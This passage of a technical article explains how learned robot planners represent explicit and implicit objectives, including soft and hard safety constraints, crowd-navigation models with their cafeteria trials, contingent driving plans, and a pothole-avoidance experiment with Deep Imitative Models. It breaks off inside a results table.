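# Explicit and implicit objectives in learned robot planners: adding safety and task constraints, and what is lost when they are built into the model

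## What it means for a robot's objective to be explicit or implicit

A robot planner is a procedure that chooses a sequence of future states or actions, called the plan, before the robot acts. A delivery robot's plan may be a few dozen positions on a corridor floor, a tenth of a second apart, while a kitchen robot's may be a short list of steps, such as opening a drawer and taking out a spoon. The trajectory the robot executes is called the rollout, and it can differ from the plan because wheels slip and people step in the way.

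Some plans are better than others, and some are unacceptable. Whatever settles which are which is the planner's objective. Control engineers write it out. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of methods from both control theory and machine learning, state the robot's problem in three parts. A system model gives the robot's next state from its current state, its command and some random disturbance. A cost function assigns a number to a whole sequence of states x and commands u, by adding up a cost at each step and a final cost at the end:

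$$J = l_N(x_N) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} l_k(x_k, u_k)$$

Constraints are limits the robot must stay within, such as the edges of a lane or the maximum force a motor can exert. The planner searches within these limits for the sequence of actions that best meets the objective.

An explicit objective is a goal, cost or constraint that the planner evaluates as a separate term when it plans, so an engineer can read, change or remove it. An implicit objective is present only in a model's weights, training data or structure. A learned planner takes some of its objectives from data. It is typically a neural network trained either on an expert's demonstrations or by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts toward those that earn a higher numerical reward. Such a network may keep a polite distance from pedestrians even though its code contains no rule for doing so.

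### Three places where an objective can sit

An objective is most plainly explicit when it is a term that the planner computes while it plans. *Rethinking the Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning-Based Automated Driving* (Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) divides any driving planner into a generator, which proposes trajectories, and a selector, which picks one. In a cost-function planner, the generator can draw feasible trajectories at random, leaving the selector to choose the one with the lowest cost. To send such a car somewhere else, an engineer changes only the term that measures the remaining distance to the goal.

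In what the same review calls regression, the network outputs a single trajectory, so the selector has nothing to choose from. The objective is instead applied earlier, through the training loss. Behaviour cloning, for instance, is supervised learning from an expert's recorded choices. The loss measures how far the network's output is from what the expert did, and training adjusts the weights to reduce that difference. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to increase a reward. The reward is a written formula, so it is explicit to the people who run the training, but the robot need not compute it afterwards, and editing the formula changes nothing until someone retrains the network.

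A model's structure can also encode an objective, through what the model conditions on and which outputs it can produce. Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018), in *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, adapted a trajectory-forecasting network to driving. The original network could not react to traffic lights because its inputs did not include the state of the light. They added that input, and more demonstrations alone would not have solved the problem. Outputs matter as much as inputs. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learning-based robotics, that a network trained to produce one trajectory with the least squared error may average incompatible demonstrations. If half the demonstrators pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, the average runs through the pillar.

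Hagedorn and colleagues list four ways designers have built a car's destination into a planner, and the choice affects how reliably the planner follows it and which goals it can handle. One is to give the network the destination as another input, but this doesn't guarantee that the network will use it. In experiments, some networks ignored the destination and relied on the correlation between the car's present and future motion. Designers can instead train a separate block of the network for each command, such as "turn left", which ties the command to the behaviour but fixes the list of commands in advance. A third option is a routing cost, which scores each candidate plan by its progress. The fourth is route attention, which removes the off-route part of the map before the network plans. Both of these last two methods work for goals that never occurred in the training data.

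*Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents* (Christoffersen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a controlled comparison. In its simulated game, an agent searches a floorplan of three to six rooms for a hint, then goes to the marker the hint names. It fails if it hits a wall, picks the wrong marker or guesses before it has seen the hint. The planner treats the rule about guessing as a precondition, so a plan can include the walk to the final marker only after a successful observation of the hint. A second version put the rules into a reward, with large penalties for hitting walls and for improper guesses. Reinforcement learning on that reward succeeded in at most 5% of episodes, and one of the agents found the hint nearly every time but failed to use it. A network that learned to copy the planner's trajectories succeeded in above 90%.

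The network followed the copied rules less reliably outside its training conditions. It succeeded in 80% of episodes with eight rooms, 50% with twelve and 36% with eighteen. Each figure comes from 50 episodes and a single training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a fall from above 90% to 36% is too large to be noise from 50 episodes. Christoffersen and colleagues claim that the planner itself complies with the rules by construction. That claim rests on argument and holds only as far as the planner's description of the rooms is correct.

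Most working systems mix the three. In a common driving design, a network proposes several trajectories and a hand-written check rejects those that would collide. Hagedorn and colleagues observe that in such hybrids it is often unclear which parts of the objective the generator enforces and which the cost function enforces. If an engineer removes the collision check and the car still avoids collisions in testing, the network was already avoiding them, and the explicit rule contributed less than its prominence in the code suggested.

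### Soft, probabilistic and hard constraints

A written constraint can be enforced more or less strictly. Brunke and colleagues express each safety requirement as a function c of the robot's state, command and disturbance, and the requirement is met when c ≤ 0. They distinguish three levels of safety.

A hard constraint requires every accepted plan to satisfy c ≤ 0 at every step. A probabilistic constraint requires c ≤ 0 to hold with at least a stated probability, such as 0.95. A soft constraint adds a penalty for violations to the objective the planner minimizes, so the planner may violate the requirement when doing so reduces the other terms by more than it increases the penalty. One standard form loosens the limit to c ≤ ε, where ε is an allowance the planner chooses, and uses a penalty that is zero only when ε is zero.

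Brunke and colleagues assign the same lowest level to a limit on the expected total of c over a whole run, although this requirement looks firmer. Reinforcement learning uses such a limit in the constrained Markov decision process, where the goal is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost under the limit. Gao and colleagues stress that this does not guarantee that any single run is safe. Nine runs with no cost and one with a cost of ten have the same average cost as ten runs with a cost of one each.

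A plan is feasible if it satisfies all hard constraints, and a problem is feasible if such a plan exists. Soft constraints alone cannot make a problem infeasible, because they penalize plans that violate them but don't rule any out.

Even a hard constraint depends on the accuracy of the model it is used with. According to Brunke and colleagues, safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem statement. If the real floor is more slippery than the modelled one, the robot can violate the constraint while carrying out a plan that satisfies it in the model. A robot can also be inside its position limit but moving too fast to stop before crossing it. Control barrier functions address this by limiting how quickly the robot may approach the edge of the safe set.

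### A worked example: one metre to the side

The trade between a new requirement and a learned habit is easiest to see with a learned prior, a probability distribution over plans that designers fit to demonstrations and that scores how typical a plan is. Rhinehart and colleagues plan with one. Writing q(s | φ) for the prior probability density of a plan s given the robot's observations φ, and p(G | s, φ) for how well the plan meets a goal G, they choose

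$$s^* = \arg\max_s \; \log q(s \mid \phi) + \log p(G \mid s, \phi)$$

The first term comes from training, but the second can change each time the robot plans, so the robot can plan for a goal that no demonstrator pursued, without being retrained.

In a simple example, a robot drives down a corridor and plans only its lateral offset y from the centre line, in metres. The demonstrators mostly kept to the middle, and the learned prior over y is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The negative logarithm of its density, apart from a constant, is y²/(2 × 0.5²) = 2y². A planner that minimises 2y² as its objective sends the robot down the centre.

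Then someone spills oil on the floor, and the robot must keep to y ≥ 1. This is a test-time constraint, a requirement added after training without retraining the model. The soft version adds a penalty w(1 − y)² wherever y is below 1, where the designer picks the weight w. The planner then minimises 2y² + w(1 − y)². Setting the derivative 4y − 2w(1 − y) to zero gives y = w/(w + 2).

| Requirement | Planned offset y (m) | Shortfall (m) | Prior density relative to its peak |
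|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | none | 1 |
| y ≥ 1, penalty with w = 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| y ≥ 1, penalty with w = 18 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| y ≥ 1, penalty with w = 198 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| y ≥ 1, hard | 1 | none | 0.135 |
| y ≥ 2, hard | 2 | none | 0.0003 |

No finite weight gets the robot to y = 1, because the penalty flattens out as y approaches 1 while the prior still pulls toward the centre. A penalty proportional to the shortfall, w(1 − y), gets the robot to exactly y = 1 when w is at least 4. That threshold is the slope of the prior cost at y = 1, which is easy to find for a parabola but much harder for a neural network whose slope changes from scene to scene.

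The hard constraint immediately gives y = 1, where the prior density is exp(−2), or about 0.135, times its peak. About 2.3% of the prior's probability lies beyond one metre, so ten thousand demonstrations would include about 230 offsets that large. If the spill is wider and the robot must keep to y ≥ 2, the ratio falls to exp(−8), about 0.0003, and ten thousand demonstrations would probably include no offsets that large. The robot is then out of distribution, meaning that its situation is unlike the model's training data and the model's outputs are unreliable. The formula still gives a density at two metres, but that value is extrapolated from the fitted curve, as would be anything else the model predicts there, such as a suitable speed.

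Adding a wall at y = 0.8, which both planners treat as a hard limit, leaves no offset that satisfies both requirements. With w = 18, the penalised planner returns 0.8. Its total cost rises only from 1.80 to 2.00, and nothing in its output distinguishes this plan from a good one. The hard-constrained planner reports that no plan exists. A programmer could make the penalised planner check its shortfall afterwards and raise an alarm, but that check is itself a hard constraint.

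If the robot's y value during execution is normally distributed around the planned value with standard deviation 0.1, a plan at exactly y = 1 leaves the robot below 1 in half of all rollouts. A probabilistic constraint requiring y ≥ 1 with probability 0.95 moves the plan to about y = 1.16.

### What speaks for each

The argument for explicit terms is that people can inspect and change them. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) illustrates this with planners that describe the world in predicates, which are true-or-false conditions such as whether the robot is holding an object. If the request changes from moving a book to moving a book and a vase, the planner reuses the same descriptions of its actions and recombines them. People can also add requirements about the order of events. The drawback is that, in less structured settings, somebody has to find a way to build and maintain these descriptions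 without engineering them again for every task.

Making an explicit objective complete is the harder problem. A cost function for driving must balance safety, comfort and progress even in situations its designers did not foresee. According to Rhinehart and colleagues, the difficulty arises when a planner's learned model covers only which motions are possible, because the reward alone must then rule out a very large number of undesirable motions. Christoffersen and colleagues give the example of a household robot that should find a person, ask what they need for the day and bring an umbrella if necessary. If the robot can predict from other observations when the umbrella is needed, nothing in the reward makes it ask, and it may learn to skip the person altogether.

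A safety rule written in plain text can still depend on one learned model to decide whether it applies and another to decide whether a plan obeys it. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps safety rules for tabletop robots as text outside the planner. Its benchmark has 93 rules, and anyone can add more, but only a few apply to any given table. A small learned model that selects them found 37% of the applicable rules across 150 unseen combinations of task and scene, compared with 24% for a search by similarity of meaning. It chose exactly the right set in fewer than 3% of cases. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then checks each plan before execution. The best version of this checker gave the right verdict on 97.7% of 390 test samples.

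Implicit objectives, by contrast, capture norms that nobody wrote down. When Rhinehart and colleagues gave their simulated car goals on the wrong side of the road, the learned prior kept it on the correct side while it still headed for them. No one can edit that rule separately, because it shares its weights with everything else the network learned about roads. If the car moved to a country that drives on the other side, there would be no term to change. Imitation is also fragile, because a small error can carry the robot into states that the expert never visited, where the next error is likely to be larger.

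### Four questions to ask of a planner

Some planners can take on a new constraint without retraining. In the corridor example, this took one extra term. A diffusion planner, which produces a plan by removing noise from a random trajectory in steps, can also accept a new cost as it plans. A network that maps camera images directly to motor commands has no obvious place to add one.

A penalty does not guarantee that the resulting plan will satisfy the constraint. The penalised robot, at 0.99 metres, falls just short, which may be acceptable for a puddle but not for the edge of a platform.

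Planners differ in whether they can detect that no plan satisfies the objective. Gao and colleagues distinguish three problems that a robot told to wash a cup may run into. If the plan mixes incompatible cleaning agents, it breaks a rule and should be repaired. If the cup is out of reach, the plan is infeasible and the robot needs a different one. If it is unclear which cup the person meant, the robot should look again or ask. A planner that cannot tell these problems apart will often respond wrongly. The planner of Christoffersen and colleagues raises an error when its search finds no valid sequence of steps, but the network that copies it has no such output and predicts a next move regardless. The system of Wu and colleagues calls for human help after three failed inspections. This is a sensible fallback, but it does not distinguish an impossible task from a possible one that the planner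 keeps getting wrong.

Enforcing the constraint can move the robot away from the positions covered by its demonstrations. It has some demonstrations from one metre off the centre line, but practically none from two metres. Counting violations does not show how this affects the learned behaviour, because the robot satisfies the constraint at both distances. Someone has to watch the rollouts for hesitation, odd speeds, or cases where the robot avoids the oil by crowding the people along the wall.

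## Robots in crowds: when the objective is part of a joint model of people and robot

In a crowded corridor, the free space a second from now depends on where people walk, and people change course to avoid whatever is coming toward them, including robots. If a planner ignores these adjustments, it finds every forward path unsafe once the surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, and the robot stops. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes this as the freezing robot problem.

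Growing uncertainty seems to be the obvious cause. A simple tracker assumes that each person keeps a constant velocity, and its predictions become more uncertain the further ahead they go. If a pedestrian's velocity has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second, their position five seconds ahead has a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. The band that contains the person with 95% probability is then about six metres wide, so a few such bands fill a room.

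More accurate prediction would narrow the bands, but Trautman (2013) argues in his doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, that a robot can freeze even if it knows each person's path exactly. One of his examples is a row of people walking shoulder to shoulder. A planner that takes their paths as given must send the robot around the whole row, although the people would have let it through. In a packed cafeteria there may be no way around. People cross such rooms by making way for one another, and a planner that doesn't model this rejects paths that are open.

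### The robot as one more pedestrian

Trautman and Krause answered with interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over smooth curves. Given the track of a person so far, it supplies a most likely continuation and a spread around it. The method gives every person such a distribution, gives the robot one too, and multiplies them together with a term for how they interact. The result is a joint model, a single probability model of the robot's motion and that of the people around it. Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, write it as

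$$p(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\psi(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n)\prod_{i \in \{R,1,\dots,n\}} p(f^i \mid z^i)$$

Here f^R is the robot's whole trajectory, f^1 to f^n are the trajectories of the n people, z holds the measurements so far, and Z makes the total probability equal one. The interaction term ψ is a product with one factor for every pair of agents at every time step. In *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (Trautman, 2017), the factor for two agents a distance d apart is 1 − exp(−d²/2γ), where γ sets the size of the margin. This factor is close to 1 when the agents are far apart and falls to 0 when they are at the same position. The 2013 version also multiplies the exponential by a strength α between 0 and 1.

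The planner then chooses the robot's actions by forecasting. It searches for the most probable joint future, executes one step of the robot's trajectory in that future, measures where everyone is and starts again. To find that future, it samples a trajectory for each agent from that agent's own model and weights the combination by ψ.

Suppose a pedestrian walks toward the robot down the corridor of the earlier example. Each one's sideways offset at the moment of passing has the same normal distribution as before, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. With γ = 0.1, the most probable joint future minimises

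$$2y_R^2 + 2y_H^2 - \ln\left(1 - e^{-5(y_R - y_H)^2}\right)$$

At the minimum, the robot and the pedestrian each move 0.30 metres to opposite sides, so their centres pass 0.60 metres apart. If the planner held the pedestrian fixed on the centre line, the robot would move 0.50 metres. The robot moves less under the joint plan because the person provides half of the gap. If the person is reading a phone and stays in the middle, the gap is 0.30 metres and the two collide, unless replanning corrects the robot's course in time. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes its prediction of people's behaviour is correct, and that this is presumably untrue.

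### Where the goal, the margin and the manners sit

Trautman treats the robot's destination as a future observation of the trajectory's last point, which pulls the entire trajectory toward the destination. An engineer can change the destination at any time, so this part of the objective is explicit, even though it takes the form of data.

Collision avoidance is explicit as well. It sits in ψ, a written formula with one or two numbers to set.

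The objective has no separate term for courtesy, so how far each party gives way depends on the spread of its motion model. Trautman calls the mean of that distribution the agent's intention and the covariance its flexibility, or willingness to compromise. If the pedestrian in the corridor had a standard deviation of 0.25 metres rather than 0.5, the robot would move four times as far as the person. An engineer could therefore make the robot more deferential by widening its distribution or narrowing everyone else's. But these distributions are also the forecasts, so narrowing the pedestrians' distributions also reduces the planner's uncertainty about where they will walk, whether or not they have become more predictable. Part of the behaviour also comes from recorded tracks, since the researchers fitted the four parameters of the human motion model to people walking through the cafeteria where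 they later tested the robot.

The planner can add a new requirement without retraining by multiplying the joint density by another factor. For the oil spill, the factor would be exp(−w(1 − y_R)²) wherever the robot's offset is below one metre, and taking logarithms gives back the penalty from the corridor example. This works for any rule the planner can compute from positions over time, such as a wider margin around a doorway or a penalty for passing between two people walking together. But a rule about whether someone has noticed the robot needs a variable the model lacks.

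A smooth factor of this kind is a soft constraint, so it doesn't guarantee that the plan will meet the requirement. With γ = 0.1, one time step with two agents' centres 0.2 metres apart multiplies the density by 0.18, and a strong enough pull toward the goal can outweigh that reduction. A factor that is exactly zero whenever the robot touches the oil would make avoiding the oil a hard constraint. A zero factor does much less to prevent collisions with people, because avoiding them also depends on people's movements, which the robot does not control.

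Sampling is a further problem because, as Trautman notes, a finite number of samples cannot provide guarantees. Trautman estimates that covering the joint space takes on the order of 2²ⁿᵀ samples for n agents and T steps. For five people and ten steps, that is 2¹⁰⁰. If every sampled future has zero weight, the planner cannot determine whether the room is blocked or the samples happened to miss a usable path. With smooth factors, even the warning of all-zero weights is missing. The robot in the cafeteria relied on a separate rule for imminent collisions, which was to stop moving forward and turn on the spot while it kept replanning.

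### Three months in a cafeteria

Trautman and colleagues tested the method in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, where a wheeled robot had to travel six metres through whoever happened to be there. Patrons hardly noticed the robot when it was low, so the team built it up to the size of a human torso and added a tablet for a face and a sun hat. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, but the planner received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Signs at the doors warned of filming and a robot, and an operator stayed within a few metres, which the researchers think probably influenced the crowd. They attempted about 800 runs and collected 488.

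A run counted as unsafe if the operator had to stop the robot because it had come within a metre of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision. The noncooperative planner predicted each person separately, with a model that included likely destinations such as the pizza counter. It was unsafe in 80 of 126 runs, or 63%. The interacting planner with the same destination model was unsafe in 21 of 108, or 19%. A simpler interacting planner without the multiple destinations was unsafe in 25 of 89, or 28%.

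The ratio of more than three to one overstates the interacting planner's advantage, because the planners did not face equally dense crowds. About 69% of the interacting planner's runs were in the three least crowded bands, compared with 41% of the noncooperative planner's. If the interacting planner had faced the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds and failed at the same rate in each band, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe, and the ratio would be two to one. The same correction gives about 42% for the simpler interacting planner. That planner still did better than the noncooperative one despite its cruder forecasts of individuals, which supports the claim that modelling cooperation matters more than predicting each person well.

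The noncooperative robot often failed by creeping along the walls, where its steering was too imprecise to avoid contact. Some of its failures were therefore due to the hardware as well as the plan, although a planner that expected people to make room would have had less reason to go near the walls.

Trautman and colleagues also report that the interacting planner performed comparably with human teleoperators at densities near one person per square metre, but they base this comparison on travel time. Above about 0.8 people per square metre, all the autonomous planners were consistently unsafe, and the interacting planner with destinations was unsafe in all five of its runs in the two most crowded bands. The six human operators never needed an emergency stop, though the researchers counted their runs as safe by definition.

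One patron worked out that the robot turned on the spot when someone blocked it, and moved around with it to stay in front. The researchers named this the robot dance. It is a small counterexample to the model, which assumes that everyone present prefers to make room.

### Giving each person a separate objective

In the joint model, an agent's flexibility is fixed when planning starts, although people become more or less accommodating as an encounter unfolds. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (Sun, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) lets it change. Its planner, DistNav, starts with a distribution over trajectories for each agent and revises the distributions one agent at a time. At each revision, it multiplies the probability of every trajectory f by exp(−c(f)), where c(f) is f's average collision penalty against the current distributions of all the other agents, and then rescales the probabilities to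 sum to one. A person walking straight ahead can end up with a distribution that has one peak on each side of the robot.

A trajectory with an average penalty of 3 keeps about 5% of its weight before rescaling, so DistNav makes collisions improbable without excluding them. It is also deliberately loose with the learned preferences, limiting how much a distribution changes in each revision but setting no strict limit on how far it ends up from where it began. Sun and colleagues justify this by arguing that the original preferences ignore other people and can lead to dangerous conflicts. However, resolving a conflict may then move the plan far from how anyone was observed to walk. They report that DistNav was safer and more efficient than every planner they compared it with, on recorded crowds and in simulation, and that its results were competitive with human walkers. But pedestrians who replay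 recorded paths cannot step aside for a robot, so success on recordings is weak evidence about cooperation.

Three years later, a group with several of the same members criticised the whole approach, including their own planner. In *Mixed strategy Nash equilibrium for crowd navigation*, Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024) object that joint decision-making models assume that people and robot share one objective. That assumption would suit a fleet of robots under central control, but strangers in a hallway each have their own destination and must rely on observing each other. On this view, cooperation should emerge from their separate decisions, and a model that builds it in assumes what it needed to predict.

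Sun and colleagues instead use game theory. Each agent in their game minimises its own expected risk of collision plus its departure from the path it would otherwise take. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Sun and colleagues prefer mixed strategies, in which an agent chooses among actions with certain probabilities, because an equilibrium in single fixed actions would require people to follow the predicted paths exactly. Their algorithm, Bayesian Recursive Nash Equilibrium, repeatedly updates the trajectory distributions, and they prove that it reaches a global equilibrium of this game. The planner ran on a four-legged robot among real people using only its onboard sensors and computer.

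The proof is about the game, and whether pedestrians play it is an empirical question. Sun and colleagues observe that researchers have not agreed on a game-theoretic model of crowd navigation. Separate objectives still make the model easier to edit, because an engineer can in principle describe a person in a hurry without changing the robot's objective. But every agent in this game tries to avoid collisions, so the game does not describe the patron who blocked the robot for fun.

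*Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation*, a survey by Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2021), divides planners that combine prediction with planning into explicit and implicit approaches. These terms can mislead because they describe how a planner models cooperation, not whether its objective is written down. An explicit approach uses a structure that designers worked out, such as a game or a list of the ways paths can wind around each other, while an implicit approach learns from example trajectories. A planner can learn cooperation from examples and still have a written goal and written constraints, as the next case does.

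### A left turn across traffic

Rhinehart, He and colleagues (2021), in *Contingencies from Observations*, isolated the trouble with optimising over other people's behaviour. A robot car wants to turn left across the path of an oncoming car, which may or may not yield. A neural network, trained on recorded trajectories, gives a probability density q to the paths x of all the cars together, given the robot's observations o. One way to plan is to choose every car's path at once, maximising

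$$\log q(x \mid o) + \log \mathcal{N}(x^r_T; g, I) + \log \delta(x)$$

The first term favors plausible joint futures. The second rewards the robot for ending near its destination g. In the third, δ(x) is 1 if the paths satisfy any added constraints and 0 if they do not. The destination and constraints are therefore explicit and can change at test time, much as in *Deep Imitative Models*.

The flaw is that the planner chooses the other car's path as well as its own. With positions in metres, ending four metres short of the destination incurs a penalty of 8 in the second term. The planner will therefore prefer a future in which the oncoming driver yields to one in which the robot ends four metres short, even if the network assigns yielding a probability nearly 3,000 times lower. Rhinehart, He and colleagues call this planner overconfident because it treats the other driver as bound by the robot's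 plan. The cafeteria planner also maximises over everyone's trajectories, so it has the same weakness in principle, though people on foot at low speed have more chances to correct for it.

Their underconfident planner makes the opposite mistake. It picks one fixed path that must do well on average across the other driver's possible actions. No fixed path through the intersection is safe for all of those actions, so the robot waits outside until the other car has gone.

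The remedy is a contingent plan, which specifies how the robot will respond to what it sees. The network generates each car's next position from all the cars' earlier positions and a random number. In the simplest version, the position is μ + σz, where the network computes μ and σ from the past positions and z is the random number. The contingency planner chooses only the robot's z values and averages the objective over random z values for the other cars. Since μ and σ depend on what the other cars have done so far, the same z values for the robot produce different paths when the other cars behave differently. The robot can edge into the intersection to show that it plans to turn, then complete the turn if the other car slows and wait if it doesn't.

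The experiment used the CARLA driving simulator and added two more manoeuvres, overtaking and a right turn at a stop sign. Each planner had 30 test episodes per manoeuvre, at three locations not in the training data. A near-expert success meant reaching the goal as quickly as an expert would, with no near-collision.

| Planner | Left turn, goal reached | Left turn, near-expert | Overtaking, near-expert | Right turn, near-expert |
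|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the other car's future | 30/30 | 16/30 | 8/30 | 2/30 |
| One fixed robot path (underconfident) | 30/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Chooses all cars' paths (overconfident) | 30/30 | 9/30 | 12/30 | 9/30 |
| Contingent plan | 29/30 | 28/30 | 27/30 | 27/30 |

All four planners nearly always completed the left turn, so completion rates would barely have distinguished them. The overconfident planner came close to a collision every time the other car failed to yield. At the left turn, it did worse than the planner with no forecast of the other car. The contingent planner used the same network as the overconfident one, so the fault was in how the overconfident planner used it.

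The "human" drivers were scripted, and the network was trained on data from scripts of the same design, which included the relevant kinds of yielding and refusing to yield. A driver who slows down and then speeds up again would be a harder test. The added constraints are also softer than in the formula, where a violation contributes minus infinity. Rhinehart, He and colleagues substitute a large negative number so that the optimiser can work with it.

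The network is adapted from PRECOG, a 2019 model by Rhinehart, McAllister, Kitani and Levine that forecasts the motion of several vehicles jointly and can condition the forecast on a goal. PRECOG predicted traffic but did not steer a robot. The later work built a planner around the adapted network.

### Predicting people while keeping a written cost

A planner can also keep its forecast of people apart from its objective. Yang and Mavrogiannis (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, had a robot and a person carry a stick around an obstacle without speaking. Their controller, IC-MPC, predicts simply that the person will keep the same velocity. It then scores sampled robot actions with a written cost, in which the final distance from the goal, squared, joins two running terms:

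$$w_{obs}J_{obs} + w_{ent}J_{ent}$$

J_obs penalises coming within half a metre of the obstacle. J_ent is an entropy that measures how uncertain the partner should be, given the motion so far, about whether the pair will pass on the left or right. It is highest at even odds, so the robot lowers its cost by committing early to a side. "Implicit" in the title refers to this signalling through movement, though the objective behind it is fully explicit.

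Because the entropy term is separate, the researchers could test it by setting its weight to zero. Twenty-four people each carried the stick three times with each controller. IC-MPC succeeded in 71 of 72 trials and the version without the entropy term in 64. Another controller, in which the robot followed a stick path predicted by a network trained on human demonstrations, succeeded in 37, though its successful trials were the quickest. Participants also rated IC-MPC as the more fluent partner. The setting was much less demanding than a lunchtime crowd, with one obstacle, a robot limited to 0.3 metres per second and participants who were mostly familiar with robots.

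Adding a term to IC-MPC is as easy as adding a factor to the joint model, but IC-MPC's obstacle term is also soft. Each time step spent 25 centimetres from the obstacle adds a penalty of about 0.69, the same as finishing 0.83 metres from the goal.

A stricter design turns the forecast into a hard constraint. In Mavrogiannis and colleagues' definition of social navigation, the robot minimises its own cost plus a weighted social cost, and its body may never overlap the predicted position of anyone else's. Such a planner can detect that no path satisfies the constraint, but its guarantee against collisions depends on how accurate the prediction is.

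The cafeteria study included a simple planner of this type. Ten times a second, it used a Gaussian process to predict where people would be half a second later, which was the time the robot needed to stop from full speed. It considered several forward speeds up to 0.3 metres per second and discarded any whose probability of collision exceeded a threshold. Trautman and colleagues classed it as always safe by design. When the crowd was denser than 0.55 people per square metre, the robot stopped moving forward and waited for the room to empty. They add that a stationary robot is hard for people to interpret, since it might be switched off or waiting for them to move.

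## Deep Imitative Models: adding a cost for potholes the model never saw

The crowd planners used a probability density to describe how people walk. A density can also describe how a competent driver drives, so the designer only has to specify the destination and any new rules. Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine built a planner this way in 2018. Its objective, given earlier, is log q(s | φ) + log p(G | s, φ). The first term is the log of a learned imitation prior, and the second is the log of a goal likelihood that the designer chooses at test time.

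The prior was trained on 25 hours of driving by the CARLA simulator's autopilot in one town, among 100 other vehicles. The network uses a laser scan of the surroundings, the car's recent positions and the state of the traffic light to forecast the next four seconds of driving in 40 steps.

### How the network scores a plan

The planner needs a network that can compute the density of any trajectory, including one that no demonstrator would drive. Many forecasting networks can't do this. Rhinehart and colleagues chose one that builds a trajectory step by step from random numbers:

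$$s_t = \mu(s_{1:t-1}, \phi) + \sigma(s_{1:t-1}, \phi)\, z_t$$

Both μ and σ depend on the positions so far, as in the later network for the left turn across traffic. Here z_t is a pair of standard normal numbers, one for each horizontal axis. The mean μ is the position the car would reach at constant velocity plus a learned correction.

The formula also works backwards. Given a trajectory, the planner can solve for the random numbers that would have produced it, z_t = σ_t⁻¹(s_t − μ_t). The density then follows from the normal distribution, with a correction for how much σ stretches space:

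$$\log q(s \mid \phi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ \log \mathcal{N}(z_t; 0, I) - \log |\det \sigma_t| \Big]$$

Suppose a car is 9 metres along a road at one step and 10 metres at the next, so that at constant speed it would reach 11 metres. If the light ahead is red, the network may predict a mean of 10.9 metres with a standard deviation of 0.05 metres. A plan that continues to 11 metres needs z = 2, and its density at that step is 0.135 times the peak. Ten steps in a row at z = 2 would reduce the density by a factor of about 500 million, so a plan that doesn't slow for the light gets a very low score even though each step is only slightly too fast.

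The planner draws random values of z, converts them to a trajectory and computes the objective. It then adjusts z along the gradient of the objective until the objective stops improving. Searching over z should be numerically easier than searching over positions, although Rhinehart and colleagues did not formally compare the two. A simple feedback controller turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking, and the planner soon runs again.

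### Goals as requirements and as preferences

The strictest goal likelihood is an indicator that puts a hard constraint on the endpoint. It equals 1 if the plan's last position lies in an allowed set and 0 otherwise. The set can be a list of points, a chain of line segments or a polygon drawn on the road. Given the earlier positions, the last one has a normal distribution, so the planner can calculate the best allowed endpoint directly and use the gradient search for the earlier positions. When the set was a list of waypoints ahead, Rhinehart and colleagues had to add the car's current position so that the car could stop.

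A Gaussian goal likelihood is softer. Its logarithm falls in proportion to the squared distance between the plan's endpoint and the goal, at a rate set by a tolerance ε. A mixture of Gaussians, one centered on each of several waypoints, lets the plan end near any of them.

The energy likelihood admits any other rule that a designer can write as a cost c on the car's position:

$$p(G \mid s, \phi) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-c(s_t \mid \phi)}$$

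To combine a destination with a hazard, the designer multiplies their likelihoods. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum of penalties, as with the extra factor for the oil spill in the crowd planner. The designer also has to decide how large to make the cost.

The size of the prior's score is little help with that decision. Over about 8,000 rounds of planning, the log prior of the chosen plans averaged 104 and the log goal likelihood averaged −4. Rhinehart and colleagues take this to mean that the prior mostly dominates and the goal has a moderate influence. However, measuring positions in centimetres instead of metres would lower the log prior by 368 without changing any plan. The choice of plan depends on how much each term changes from one candidate to another, which varies with the scene.

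Whichever of these goal types it uses, the planner does not report when no acceptable plan exists. A normal distribution gives every position some density, so even an endpoint inside a building has a best plan, and the warning has to come from a low score. Rhinehart and colleagues tested this on 1,650 held-out scenes, with a threshold set one standard deviation below the average score on validation data. The share of plans that passed was 89.4% for goals where the expert actually went, 73.8% for ordinary waypoints 20 metres ahead, and 2.5% for points 2.5 metres off the road. The threshold therefore catches most bad goals but also rejects about a quarter of routine ones.

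### Potholes that existed only on a map

The pothole experiment tested a rule that was absent from training. Rhinehart and colleagues marked potholes on a cost map but left the simulated road smooth. They typically placed the potholes on the right side of the lane, about 15 metres before each waypoint, and blurred their edges. Driving over one did nothing to the car, and a run succeeded if the car reached its destination without a collision, so hitting potholes could not by itself make a run fail. In each town, they did ten runs with the pothole cost and ten without it, all using the Gaussian mixture for the destination.

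| Town | Pothole cost | Potholes hit | Successful runs | Time in wrong lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town | Off | 177 of 230 (77%) | 100% | 0.00% |
| Training town | On | 10 of 230 (4%) | 90% | 1.53% |
| Test town | Off | 82 of 154 (53%) | 100% | 0.41% |
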